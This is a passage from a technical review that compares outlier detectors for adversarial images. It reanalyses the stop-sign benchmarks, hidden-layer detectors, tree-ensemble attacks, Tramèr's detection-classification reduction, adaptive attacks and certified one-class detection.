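- Include harmless changes, such as random noise and pictures from another camera, among the images that the detector should accept.
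- Calculate precision for a realistic share of attacks, not only for a balanced test set.
- Give results for each attack separately, with a margin of error from repeated runs.
- Compare against something trivial, such as Quantiles or a check for bright border pixels.
- Add an adaptive attack, since a rate measured on fixed attacks says little about an attacker who knows of the detector.

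## Studies that compare detectors directly

Premise 3 is that a detector's outlier score rises when an attack moves an image. Judging by their formulas, many detectors will probably barely respond to a small attack, but only an experiment can show how they compare. The best experiment would fit detectors from all five families on the same clean images and run them on the same FGSM and PGD images. A brief search of the literature found no such study, though one may exist. *PyOD* (2019) already covered both classical and neural detectors, so software is not the obstacle.

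*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) reports that standard benchmarks for out-of-distribution detectors, such as OpenOOD, cover only natural changes in the data and image corruptions, so they don't compare detectors on adversarial images. The paper also reports that these detectors have difficulty recognising attacks such as PGD as outliers.

The direct evidence comes from narrower experiments: a small test on stop signs, a comparison of three classical scores on a classifier's hidden layers, and a study of attacks on tree-based classifiers. Studies of data poisoning also compare outlier detectors, but they test whether a detector can find planted examples in a training set, so their rankings may not apply to adversarial images given to a trained classifier.

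### Adversarial stop signs

In *Deep One-Class Classification*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced Deep SVDD and compared detectors on photographs of German stop signs. They fitted each detector on 780 clean photographs and scored 270 other clean photographs and 20 adversarial ones. They made the adversarial images by running the Boundary attack on randomly chosen stop signs from the test set. All images were 32 by 32 pixels with normalised contrast.

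The classical detectors were a one-class SVM, an Isolation Forest and kernel density estimation (KDE), which adds up a new image's similarities to the images it was fitted on. The neural detectors were an autoencoder and two versions of Deep SVDD. The one-class version pulls all clean images towards a centre, while the soft-boundary version shrinks a sphere around them and allows a few to fall outside it. Ruff and colleagues left out Local Outlier Factor because it has no training phase and doesn't learn a model of the normal data. They also tried AnoGAN, which uses a generative network, but it failed to train with so few images.

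The table gives the AUROCs in percent. The third column shows how much each result varied over ten training runs. The last column is a calculated sampling error, which the next subsection explains.

| Detector | AUROC | Standard deviation over ten runs | Standard error from the choice of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class Deep SVDD | 80.3 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Autoencoder | 79.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Soft-boundary Deep SVDD | 77.8 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
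| Isolation Forest | 73.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| One-class SVM | 67.5 | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| KDE | 60.5 | 1.7 | 6.9 |

Ruff and colleagues conclude that the neural detectors generally perform better, but these received the whole image, while the classical detectors received only the leading PCA components, enough to keep 95% of the variance. With 780 fitting images, at most 779 of the 3,072 components have any variance, so this step removed at least 2,293 directions in which the clean signs never vary. A change in one of those directions would clearly indicate an attack, but the classical detectors could not detect it. The performance gap may therefore come partly from the PCA step.

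The one-class SVM also had an advantage, though probably a small one. Ruff and colleagues chose its kernel width from ten values by testing each on a random 10% of the test images. If they did the same for the stop signs, they used 29 images, of which an average of two were adversarial, too few to show which width detects attacks best.

It is also unclear how well the results apply to a detector used in practice, because every picture in the test shows a stop sign. A detector fitted on all kinds of traffic signs would have to allow for much more variation among clean images. A detector that uses the classifier's label might compare an attacked stop sign with speed-limit signs, which could make the attack easier to catch.

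### What twenty adversarial images can show

Each adversarial image scores higher than some share of the clean images, and the AUROC is the average of these shares. The stop-sign test has only 20 adversarial images, so if one moved from below all the clean images to above all of them, the AUROC would rise by 5 points.

The Hanley-McNeil formula estimates the resulting standard error. For an AUROC of $A$, measured on $n_a$ adversarial and $n_c$ clean images, it is

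$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_a-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_c-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_a n_c}},$$

$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

$Q_1$ estimates the chance that two random adversarial images both outscore the same clean image, and $Q_2$ the chance that one adversarial image outscores two random clean images. With $A=0.80$, $n_a=20$ and $n_c=270$,

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.16+0.51+19.13}{5400}}\approx 0.06.$$

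The formulas for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ assume a particular shape for the score distributions. If both groups' scores instead follow bell curves of equal width, the standard error is about 0.05.

For one-class Deep SVDD, the formula gives a 95% range of about 0.68 to 0.92, which includes the results of the autoencoder, soft-boundary Deep SVDD and Isolation Forest. The standard deviations that Ruff and colleagues report are smaller because they measure how much the result changes when one retrains the detector and tests it on the same images.

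The ranges alone make the comparison look slightly worse than it is. All the detectors scored the same images, so an unusually easy set of adversarial images would probably raise all the results together. Suppose the sampling errors of any two detectors have a correlation of 0.5. The lead of one-class Deep SVDD is then:

| Compared with | Lead in points | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 1.2 | 0.2 |
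| Isolation Forest | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| One-class SVM | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| KDE | 19.8 | 3.0 |

Researchers usually require a lead of at least about two standard errors as evidence of a real difference. The test therefore supports ranking Deep SVDD above KDE and, weakly, above the one-class SVM, for this attack and this preparation of the images. It can't determine the order of Deep SVDD, the autoencoder and Isolation Forest. Halving the standard error to 0.03 would take about 90 adversarial images.

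### Later papers that reused the stop-sign test

At least five later papers used the stop-sign test, but they add less evidence than their number suggests.

*Anomaly Detection using One-Class Neural Networks* (2018) changed the task. Its fitting data combined all 1,050 clean stop signs with 100 adversarial ones, so 8.7% of the data were adversarial. The paper's own method, OC-NN, trains a network with a loss like that of the one-class SVM. The comparison also included RCAE, an autoencoder with a training loss designed to tolerate outliers. The table sets the AUROCs beside those of Ruff and colleagues:

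| Detector | Clean fitting data | 8.7% adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| One-class Deep SVDD | 80.3 | 67.1 |
| Soft-boundary Deep SVDD | 77.8 | 67.5 |
| Isolation Forest | 73.8 | 53.4 |
| One-class SVM | 67.5 | 52.5 |
| KDE | 60.5 | 51.5 |
| Autoencoder | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| OC-NN | not tested | 63.5 |
| RCAE | not tested | 87.4 |

The classical detectors did little better than guessing when the fitting data contained adversarial images. Isolation Forest lost about 20 points, and both versions of Deep SVDD lost at least 10. Contamination of the fitting data is a likely reason for the drops, but the experiment also used a different set of adversarial images, which may explain part of them.

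The autoencoder's result and its standard deviation of 3.0 are the same in both columns. Retraining the network on different data would be unlikely to produce an exact match. The result probably comes from the earlier paper, in which case it does not show how an ordinary autoencoder handles contaminated data.

*Anomaly Detection by One Class Latent Regularized Networks* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports an AUROC of 96.9 for a detector with two autoencoders. Its table repeats the six results of Ruff and colleagues and adds 87.4 for RCAE, which matches the result from the contaminated data. If the RCAE figure comes from that data, the table mixes two tasks, and RCAE's lead over Deep SVDD is weak evidence that RCAE is the better detector.

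A score of 96.9 is high enough that sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the lead over Deep SVDD, but tuning might explain part of it. Chen and colleagues chose the weights of the five terms in their training loss by experiment "to yield optimum results", and they don't mention using a separate set of images to do this. Their detector scored about 49 with two of the terms, 55 with four and 96 with all five. The ordinary autoencoder in the 2018 test scored 79.1. Autoencoder detectors thus ranged from chance level to nearly perfect on similar tests.

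Perera and Patel obtained the original adversarial images from Ruff and colleagues, which makes their test the most directly comparable. They ran only their own methods and copied the other results from the 2018 paper. Their main method gives an SVDD both an autoencoder's latent vector and its reconstruction error. They list an AUROC of 85.2 for this method in their table, but in the text they report 94.0 for a simpler version without the reconstruction error and a 2.6% improvement on that with the main method. These results contradict each other. An AUROC of 85.2 would be less than one standard error above Deep SVDD's, while one in the mid-nineties would be a clear improvement.

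*DDR-ID* (2020), which splits an image into two parts with a pair of autoencoders, also took AUROCs for competing methods from earlier publications. This is reasonable if the test images and set-up are identical, but it means that several tables can repeat one measurement. For example, the one-class SVM's AUROC of 67.5 appears in three of the papers but comes from a single experiment with 20 adversarial images.

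*Discriminative Multi-level Reconstruction under Compact Latent Space for One-Class Novelty Detection* (2020) reports that its autoencoder beat every competing method on the stop signs. The autoencoder removed the adversarial noise as it copied the images, which left a large reconstruction error. The large error suggests that the attack left a fair amount of noise in the images. The Boundary attack produces noisy images when stopped early, so these stop signs may be easier to detect than images from DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner.

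### Three classical scores on the same hidden layers

Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, avoided the problem of unequal inputs by applying a one-class SVM, the class-wise Mahalanobis distance and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) to the same activations from four layers of a classifier. They tested 24 combinations of two networks (DenseNet and ResNet), three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) and four attacks.

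All three detectors calculate a score in each of four layers, and a logistic regression combines these scores into a probability that the image is adversarial. The scores come from outlier detection, but the complete detectors are supervised, because Craighero and colleagues trained the logistic regression on labelled clean, noisy and adversarial images. They counted the noisy images as normal. They also used labelled images to choose $\nu$ and the kernel width for the one-class SVM, the number of neighbours for LID, and, for the Mahalanobis detector, the size of a small adjustment made to the image before scoring. In the main test, the labelled adversarial images came from the same attack as the adversarial test images.

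ENAD, their own detector, feeds all twelve scores into one logistic regression. These are the AUROCs in percent, averaged over the six pairs of network and data set:

| Attack | LID | Mahalanobis | One-class SVM | ENAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| BIM | 96.1 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 99.4 |
| DeepFool | 83.0 | 88.1 | 88.3 | 90.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 82.9 | 91.9 | 93.0 | 94.7 |

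All the detectors catch FGSM and BIM more reliably than the two attacks that minimise the change to the image. Of the three single detectors, the one-class SVM came first in 12 of the 24 combinations, the Mahalanobis distance in 11 and LID in one. The first two were within one point of each other in 17 combinations. The tables include no margins of error, so their order in any one of those 17 is not strong evidence that one is better.

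The results are similar because both detectors measure distance in the same way. Before fitting the one-class SVM, Craighero and colleagues subtract the average activations of a class and whiten the result, which makes the ordinary distance used by the SVM's kernel equal to Mahalanobis distance. The main remaining difference is that the Mahalanobis detector's boundary is always an ellipse around the average, while the SVM's boundary can follow the data more closely.

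Craighero and colleagues measured the effect of whitening in one setting, the Carlini-Wagner attack on DenseNet and CIFAR-10. Whitening the activations raised the one-class SVM's AUROC from 82.56 to 90.24. The Mahalanobis detector scored 87.42, so the SVM outperformed it only with whitening.

Detectors with similar averages can catch different images. On DenseNet, Craighero and colleagues found many adversarial images that only the one-class SVM or only the Mahalanobis detector recognised. This helps explain why ENAD had the best or joint-best AUROC in 22 of the 24 combinations.

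LID's low results may partly reflect the set-up. The other two detectors compare an image with the classifier's training images, but LID compares it with the correctly classified test images, from which the adversarial images were made. An adversarial image's nearest neighbour may therefore be its own original, especially in early layers, where the two are still close. Suppose a clean image has neighbours at distances of 8, 9 and 10, which gives a LID of 9.1. After the attack, its original lies 1.74 away and the next two neighbours lie about 8.2 and 9.2 away, so the LID falls to 1.7. LID is supposed to rise under attack, although the logistic regression can also learn to treat a fall as evidence of one. But this fall disappears when the attacker alters a photograph that is not in the reference data.

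### When the attack is new

Craighero and colleagues also chose all the settings and trained the logistic regressions on FGSM alone, then tested the detectors on the three other attacks. This is closer to a defender's position. The AUROCs, averaged as before, were:

| Attack | LID | Mahalanobis | One-class SVM | ENAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 73.4 | 97.4 | 97.5 | 91.2 |
| DeepFool | 71.5 | 80.0 | 83.1 | 81.4 |
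| Carlini-Wagner | 76.4 | 87.3 | 90.3 | 88.8 |

The one-class SVM beats the Mahalanobis distance in 14 of 18 combinations when the detectors have no examples of the attack, compared with 9 when they do. Without those examples, ENAD loses its advantage and is the best of the four detectors in only 7 combinations.

The combined detector, ENAD, had its largest failure against BIM on DenseNet and CIFAR-100, where it scored 60.27, while the Mahalanobis detector scored 98.11 and the one-class SVM 95.84. LID scored 31.45, so it usually ranked BIM images as less suspicious than clean ones. ENAD's logistic regression had learned its weights for the twelve scores from FGSM, and some of those scores probably ranked BIM and clean images in the wrong order.

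Craighero and colleagues' layer-by-layer results on DenseNet suggest a similar problem with choosing layers. The middle layers were best for detecting FGSM and the last layer for BIM, while the best layer for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner depended on the data set. Weights that suit FGSM can therefore emphasise the wrong layers for other attacks.

These results can also be set beside those of Wójcik and colleagues, who put autoencoders on the hidden layers of the same kinds of network. Both studies include DeepFool on DenseNet and CIFAR-10:

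| Detector | Labelled adversarial images in training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders with Isolation Forest | None | 65.3 |
| Mahalanobis | FGSM | 82.9 |
| One-class SVM | FGSM | 82.8 |
| Mahalanobis | DeepFool | 82.7 |
| One-class SVM | DeepFool | 84.7 |
| Autoencoders with a supervised classifier | Yes | 88.3 |

The networks and attack settings may differ between the studies, so small gaps in the table mean little. But the autoencoder measurements come both first and last, depending on whether the final step learned from labelled attacks. Labels make a difference of 23 points in this example, while the three detectors with labels from the attack or a similar training set are within 6 points of one another. A comparison of classical and neural detectors that ignores labels could therefore favour either kind.

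### Tree-based classifiers

Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, tested Local Outlier Factor and Isolation Forest on attacks against a different kind of classifier, the tree ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no questions to an end point, or leaf. The study used ordinary random forests, boosted trees and GROOT, a type of random forest designed to be harder to attack.

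Of the eight data sets, mnist2v4 contains images of handwritten digits and fmnist2v4 contains images of clothing. Each image has 784 pixel values. The other six data sets are tables of measurements with 5 to 254 features.

The attack is guaranteed to find the closest adversarial example. Devos and colleagues also made two sets of adversarial examples with larger perturbation limits, equal to two and five times the median perturbation of the closest ones. They fitted Local Outlier Factor and Isolation Forest with default settings, and for most data sets they mixed 500 adversarial examples with 2,500 clean ones. With these sample sizes, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.012, a fifth of the standard error in the stop-sign test.

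Both outlier detectors did poorly in most tests. They did better on three tabular data sets when the changes were five times the median. Devos and colleagues explain that examples changed this much begin to lie far from the training data, and add that these three data sets have the fewest features. The second explanation doesn't fit completely, because covtype, one of the three, has 54 features, while higgs, which is not one of them, has only 33.

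The two detectors also did better on attacks against GROOT. Fooling a GROOT forest takes a larger change, so the adversarial examples lie further from the clean data. A more robust classifier can therefore make the same outlier detector more useful.

Devos and colleagues' own detector, the OC-score, did best overall. It records which leaf an input reaches in each tree, then finds the training example with the same predicted label whose leaves match most closely. The score is the number of trees in which the two reach different leaves.

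The reasoning is that an ensemble has far more possible combinations of leaves than training examples. In one example, eight small trees trained on 20,600 records of house prices have 385,214 possible combinations. An attack has to push the input into different leaves to change the label, and the resulting combination is often unlike any in the training data.

The OC-score is a nearest-neighbour detector, so its success counts as a success for proximity-based detectors, which include Local Outlier Factor. It differs from Local Outlier Factor mainly in that it uses the classifier's internal state instead of the raw input, and compares the input only with examples of the predicted class. The test does not show how Local Outlier Factor or Isolation Forest would perform with the same information.

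Devos and colleagues also tried a measure called ambiguity, which flags inputs whose predicted probability is close to 50%. For a two-class model that gives an input a probability $p$ of belonging to one class, it is

$$1-|2p-1|.$$

Ambiguity detected the closest adversarial examples on every data set, because these lie just over the classifier's boundary. It usually became less effective as the changes grew. On phoneme, a tabular data set with five features, average ambiguity was 0.017 for clean examples, 0.68 for the closest adversarial examples, and 0.008 for those with the largest limit on changes. The classifier was therefore more confident about this last group than about clean data. Outlier detectors on raw inputs, by contrast, miss small changes and respond only to large ones, so the limit on the attack's changes can by itself determine which method does better.

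### Which rankings repeat

The table includes two comparisons from earlier sections, by Raghuram and colleagues and by Rojas, because they also ran several detectors on the same attacks.

| Study | What the detectors read | Adversarial images used in fitting or tuning | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff and colleagues | Pixels, or PCA components for the classical detectors | A few, for the one-class SVM | Deep SVDD, but not clearly ahead of the autoencoder or Isolation Forest |
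| *Anomaly Detection using One-Class Neural Networks* | Pixels | 100 unlabelled | RCAE |
| Craighero and colleagues, known attack | Hidden layers | Labelled, same attack | ENAD; one-class SVM and Mahalanobis about level |
| Craighero and colleagues, new attack | Hidden layers | Labelled, FGSM only | One-class SVM |
| Devos and colleagues | Raw inputs, or tree leaves for the OC-score | None | OC-score |
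| Raghuram and colleagues | Hidden layers | None for the best detector | Class counts among nearest neighbours |
| Rojas | Hidden layers | FGSM, for tuning | Students on MNIST and SVHN; Mahalanobis on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |

These studies don't consistently rank either classical or neural detectors higher. Neural detectors did better on the stop signs, where the classical ones had a reduced input, while Rojas's results favor classical detectors in some cases and neural detectors in others. The one-class SVM came second to last on the stop signs but first on hidden layers when the attack was new. These two results don't contradict each other, because the tests compared it with different detectors and gave it very different input.

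The clearest repeated result is that LID performs poorly. It had the lowest AUROC of the three single detectors in 21 of Craighero and colleagues' 24 combinations and in all 18 with a new attack, and Raghuram and colleagues also found it did poorly in nearly every scenario. Another repeated result is that larger changes were easier to catch, at least for detectors that measure distance or reconstruction error. This was true of Local Outlier Factor and Isolation Forest on some of the tables, and of MagNet's detector when Aldahdooh and colleagues retested it.

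None of the seven comparisons includes HBOS, ECOD, COPOD, angle-based detection or feature bagging, so the expectation that these detectors will miss small attacks on raw pixels is still based on the formulas examined earlier in this report.

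## Attacks that take the detector into account

An attack by someone who knows about the detector is the hardest test of premise 4, that a threshold holds for new data and new attacks. Most of the detection rates so far come from fixed attacks, which target only the classifier. These rates are upper estimates of the protection against an attacker who knows about the detector.

A budget of 8/255 allows a vast number of altered versions of one photograph. A fixed attack produces only one of them, but an attacker who knows of the detector can submit any version that fools the classifier. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the images from each of three successful fixed attacks, and its misses are independent across the three attacks. It catches all three versions of a photograph only $0.8^3=51\%$ of the time. If the attacker knows which versions the detector misses, 49% of the photographs get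 through instead of 20%.

Even a different budget can change the result completely, as Aldahdooh and colleagues' retest of MagNet showed.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detectors and concluded that adversarial images are much harder to detect than researchers had thought.

A detector that an attacker can evade may still force a larger change to the image. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) tested one detector on CIFAR-10 against an attack designed to avoid it. The attack escaped detection 78% of the time, but the median distance between the attacked and original images rose from 0.31 to 0.81.

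### What the attacker knows

*Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Frederickson, Moore and colleagues, 2018) defines three levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows everything about the model. One with limited knowledge knows part of the model and may have similar data to train a substitute. One with zero knowledge knows nothing about the model before developing the attack.

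These levels describe knowledge of a single model. A classifier with a detector in front of it has two parts, and the attacker may know one better than the other:

| Attack | Knowledge of the classifier | Knowledge of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack, fixed | Only the labels it returns | Zero |
| Images made on a substitute network | Limited | Zero |
| FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner, fixed | Perfect | Zero |
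| Adaptive white-box attack | Perfect | Perfect |

"White-box" in a detection study may therefore mean only that the attacker knew the classifier, not necessarily the detector. The adaptive attack in the earlier checklist belongs in the last row.

Assuming that the attacker has perfect knowledge is often unrealistic, but Frederickson and colleagues consider it useful for studying the worst case. They add that relying on the attacker's ignorance for security has proved ineffective.

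A test at this level can still overstate robustness, because the researcher's attack may not find the worst image. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a detector of product defects against attacks with a budget of 8/255. An attack that accounted for every part of the detector reduced the AUROC to 67.1%, 62.5% and 55.4% on three data sets. These scores were mostly 5 to 10 points lower than with ordinary PGD, but on the second data set, VisA, PGD did slightly more damage. An attacker with perfect knowledge could have used PGD there, so the 62.5% overstates the detector's robustness.

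### Are detectors without gradients safer?

Five of the six common attacks rely on gradients, which suggests that a detector without useful gradients would be harder to attack. Isolation Forest has no useful gradient because its score depends only on which side of each cut an image falls. The score stays the same until a change moves the image across a cut, and then it jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can't use it to find changes that lower the score.

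*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forests* (2019) protects a neural network classifier by replacing its last few layers with random forests. According to the paper, white-box attacks then fail because the forests are not differentiable, and black-box attacks are harder because the output combines many trees instead of giving one continuous probability.

The argument fits Local Outlier Factor (LOF) less well. In the earlier example with points on a line, a new point at 0.80 had a LOF score of 3.67. Moving it to 0.81 leaves its neighbours the same and raises the score to 3.73. LOF can therefore change smoothly with the input, although it may jump when one neighbour replaces another. Such changes of neighbour can hinder an attacker's search. In work on poisoning, Frederickson and colleagues found that an attack often got stuck when it had to account for the distance to the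 $k$-th nearest neighbour.

A missing gradient only makes gradient-based search harder. Images that would fool both the classifier and the detector still exist, and an attacker may find them another way. The Boundary attack, for example, uses no gradients. Decision trees have no useful gradients, yet the attack used by Devos and colleagues always finds the closest adversarial example for a tree ensemble.

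If an attack fails only because it cannot use the gradients, the detector looks more robust than it is. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, warn that this problem, called gradient masking, can mislead an evaluation. One warning sign is a black-box attack that does better than an adaptive white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker knows more. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) checked its own detector for this and found no such case. Another sign is single-step FGSM doing better than PGD.

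There is little direct evidence on LOF and Isolation Forest. Devos and colleagues tested both, but with attacks aimed at the classifier. Indirect evidence comes from *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), which contaminated the fitting data of several detectors. In the worst condition for each, LOF, nearest neighbours and angle-based detection lost more than 0.64 in F1, while Isolation Forest, HBOS, PCA and a support vector machine lost no more than 0.068. The presence of gradients doesn't explain this difference, because the stable group includes both Isolation Forest, which has no useful gradients, and PCA, whose score is smooth. However, the study poisoned industrial data, and the ranking may be different for evasion with images.

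### Tramèr's reduction

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a result that applies to every detector, with or without gradients. Tramèr treats a classifier and a detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels the clean image correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within $\epsilon$. Tramèr shows how to turn any system that is robust at distance $\epsilon$ into a classifier that never rejects and is robust on the same image at distance $\epsilon/2$.

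The new classifier handles an input $\hat x$ as follows:

1. Run the original system on $\hat x$. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search all the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, pick a label at random.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved a clean image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat x$. The search in step 2 cannot come up empty, because $x$ itself is within reach and the system accepts it. Any other image $x'$ that the search finds satisfies

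$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon.$$

Within that distance of $x$, the system never accepts an image with a wrong label, so the label of $x'$ is correct.

For example, suppose a clean horse image lies at 0 on a line and a clean truck image at 10. The system labels points within 1 of either image and rejects the rest, which makes it robust at $\epsilon=8$. If an attacker moves the horse to 4, the system rejects it. The new classifier then searches from 0 to 8. In that range, the system accepts only the points between 0 and 1, so the new classifier outputs "horse".

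Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including the maximum rule and the $L_2$ distance. It doesn't cover attacks that place a patch on the image, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't obey this inequality.

It is infeasible to run this classifier by checking every possible image. With $\epsilon=8/255$, the search lets each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image move up or down by as many as four brightness levels ($\epsilon/2$), which gives up to $9^{3072}$ images, a number with more than 2,900 digits.

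A reverse construction turns a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into an equally slow detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an input if any image within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different label, so it also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust.

### Checking large claims

The reduction can be used to check whether a published detection result is plausible. A detection result at distance $\epsilon$ implies that a classifier exists with at least the same robust accuracy at $\epsilon/2$, and researchers have tested robust classifiers much more thoroughly than detectors. If the implied classifier would be far better than any known one, either the detection result does not hold for all attacks or it is also an unreported breakthrough in robust classification.

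When a paper gives a false-positive rate and a detection rate, Tramèr estimates the robust accuracy as at least

$$1-(\text{false-positive rate}+\text{share of attacks missed}+\text{classifier's error on clean images}).$$

The nearest-neighbour detector by Raghuram and colleagues has figures of 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10, which gives 56% at an $L_2$ distance of 4. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at a distance of 2.

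Of the 14 defences that Tramèr checked, 12 implied a classifier better than the best known at the time. Several of them appear in earlier sections:

| Detector | Data set | Budget $\epsilon$ | Implied robust accuracy | Best known classifier at $\epsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 0.5 per pixel | 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues (LID) | MNIST | $L_2$ of 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
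| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST | $L_2$ of 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ of 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ of 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis) | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | 81% | 59% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 per pixel | 76% | 30% |

The claim in the third row cannot hold for all attacks. A distance of 8.9 is larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace the image with a genuine digit of another class.

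Most of these papers tested fixed attacks. Tramèr treats their results as estimates of the worst case, though their authors may never have meant them that way. The gaps in the table are therefore more a sign of how far a rate on fixed attacks can be from the worst case than of errors in the experiments. The classifiers in the last column date from 2022 or earlier, and better ones would narrow the gaps. A result that passes the check could still be wrong.

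The main objection is that the implied classifier is extremely slow, and a slow classifier might be much easier to make robust than a fast one. Tramèr does not rule this out but gives two reasons to doubt it. First, the construction needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, for instance, training on adversarial images reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training set, so the difficulty is generalising to new images. Second, the construction uses its unlimited computing power only when it labels an image, not during training.

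Results for certified defences, which are mathematically proven to work for perturbations up to a given size, closely match the reduction. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separately developed certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When the perturbation limits were doubled to 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector, the figures were 33% and 32%.

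### A verifier trained on adaptive attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured how well a detector can perform when the attack also targets it. They left the classifier unchanged and trained a copy of it, the verifier, on adversarial images made with knowledge of both networks. An image's outlier score is 1 minus the verifier's probability for the classifier's label. Because it is trained on adversarial images, the verifier is a supervised detector rather than an outlier detector fitted on clean images.

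They compared it with four other detectors. Two read the classifier's hidden layers: a logistic regression on the activations, and a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between activations. The other two measure the classifier's confidence, one from its highest class probability and the other from an "energy" score that combines all its raw class scores. Each detector faced a PGD attack at 8/255 aimed at its own score. The table gives the detection rates in percent at a false-positive rate of 5%, averaged over three training runs:

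| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 38.8 | 41.7 | 46.9 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Highest class probability | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The four baselines flagged a smaller share of adversarial images than of clean ones. Their AUROCs were between 0.006 and 0.37, so the attacks made adversarial images look more normal to them than clean photographs. The verifier's AUROC was about 0.80 on all three data sets, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it caught only 22% to 29% of the attacks.

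These results pass Tramèr's check. On CIFAR-10, with the thresholds that Vashagh and Razavi-Far set in advance, the verifier missed 57.2% of attacks and flagged 5.6% of clean images, and the classifier mislabelled 6.6% of clean images. Together, these rates imply a robust accuracy of about 31%, far below the 79% that Tramèr gives for the best classifier at 4/255.

The advantage comes from training on adaptive attacks. Without that training, the verifier's AUROC against PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.01. The "signatures" in the method's name are patterns of activations typical of each class, which help generate harder training images. Removing them raised the AUROC against PGD on CIFAR-10 from 0.79 to 0.83, but made the verifier less accurate on clean images.

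The verifier was trained only on PGD attacks under the maximum rule. It did about as well against two other attacks under the same rule, but a Carlini-Wagner attack with an $L_2$ limit of 3.0 reduced the detection rate to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on SVHN. On STL-10 the rate was 62.0%. Image size may explain the difference. A limit of 8/255 per value allows an $L_2$ change of at most 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so 3.0 is much larger than any change in the training attacks. STL-10 images normally have 96 by 96 pixels, and at that size 8/255 allows a change of up to 5.2, which is more than 3.0.

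### Detection with a guarantee

Certified detection relies on a proof of robustness instead of tests against particular attacks. In *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), Béthune, Novello and colleagues trained a network to estimate how far an image lies inside or outside the region of normal data. The network is 1-Lipschitz, so moving an image by an $L_2$ distance of $\epsilon$ changes its score by at most $\epsilon$.

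An attacker can therefore raise a normal image's outlier score by at most $\epsilon$ and lower an outlier's score by at most $\epsilon$. If the outlier's score $s$ was higher by more than $2\epsilon$, the two stay in the right order. The certified AUROC is the share of pairs with such a gap:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_\epsilon=P\big(s(\text{outlier})-s(\text{normal})>2\epsilon\big).$$

No attack within the radius can push the AUROC below this value, whatever the attacker knows.

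Béthune and colleagues treated one class as normal and the other classes as outliers. The certified AUROCs in percent were:

| Radius ($L_2$) | Digit 6 normal | MNIST average | CIFAR-10 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7 | 95.5 | 57.4 |
| 8/255 | 98.1 | 93.2 | 53.1 |
| 16/255 | 97.2 | 89.9 | 48.8 |
| 36/255 | 93.1 | 78.4 | 38.4 |
| 72/255 | 74.9 | 57.5 | 22.5 |

The result for digit 6 is better than average. With digit 2 as the normal class, the guarantee falls from 90.6 to 14.1. On CIFAR-10, the detector is only slightly better than guessing, even without an attack. Béthune and colleagues acknowledge that Euclidean distance between pixels is a poor measure for complex images.

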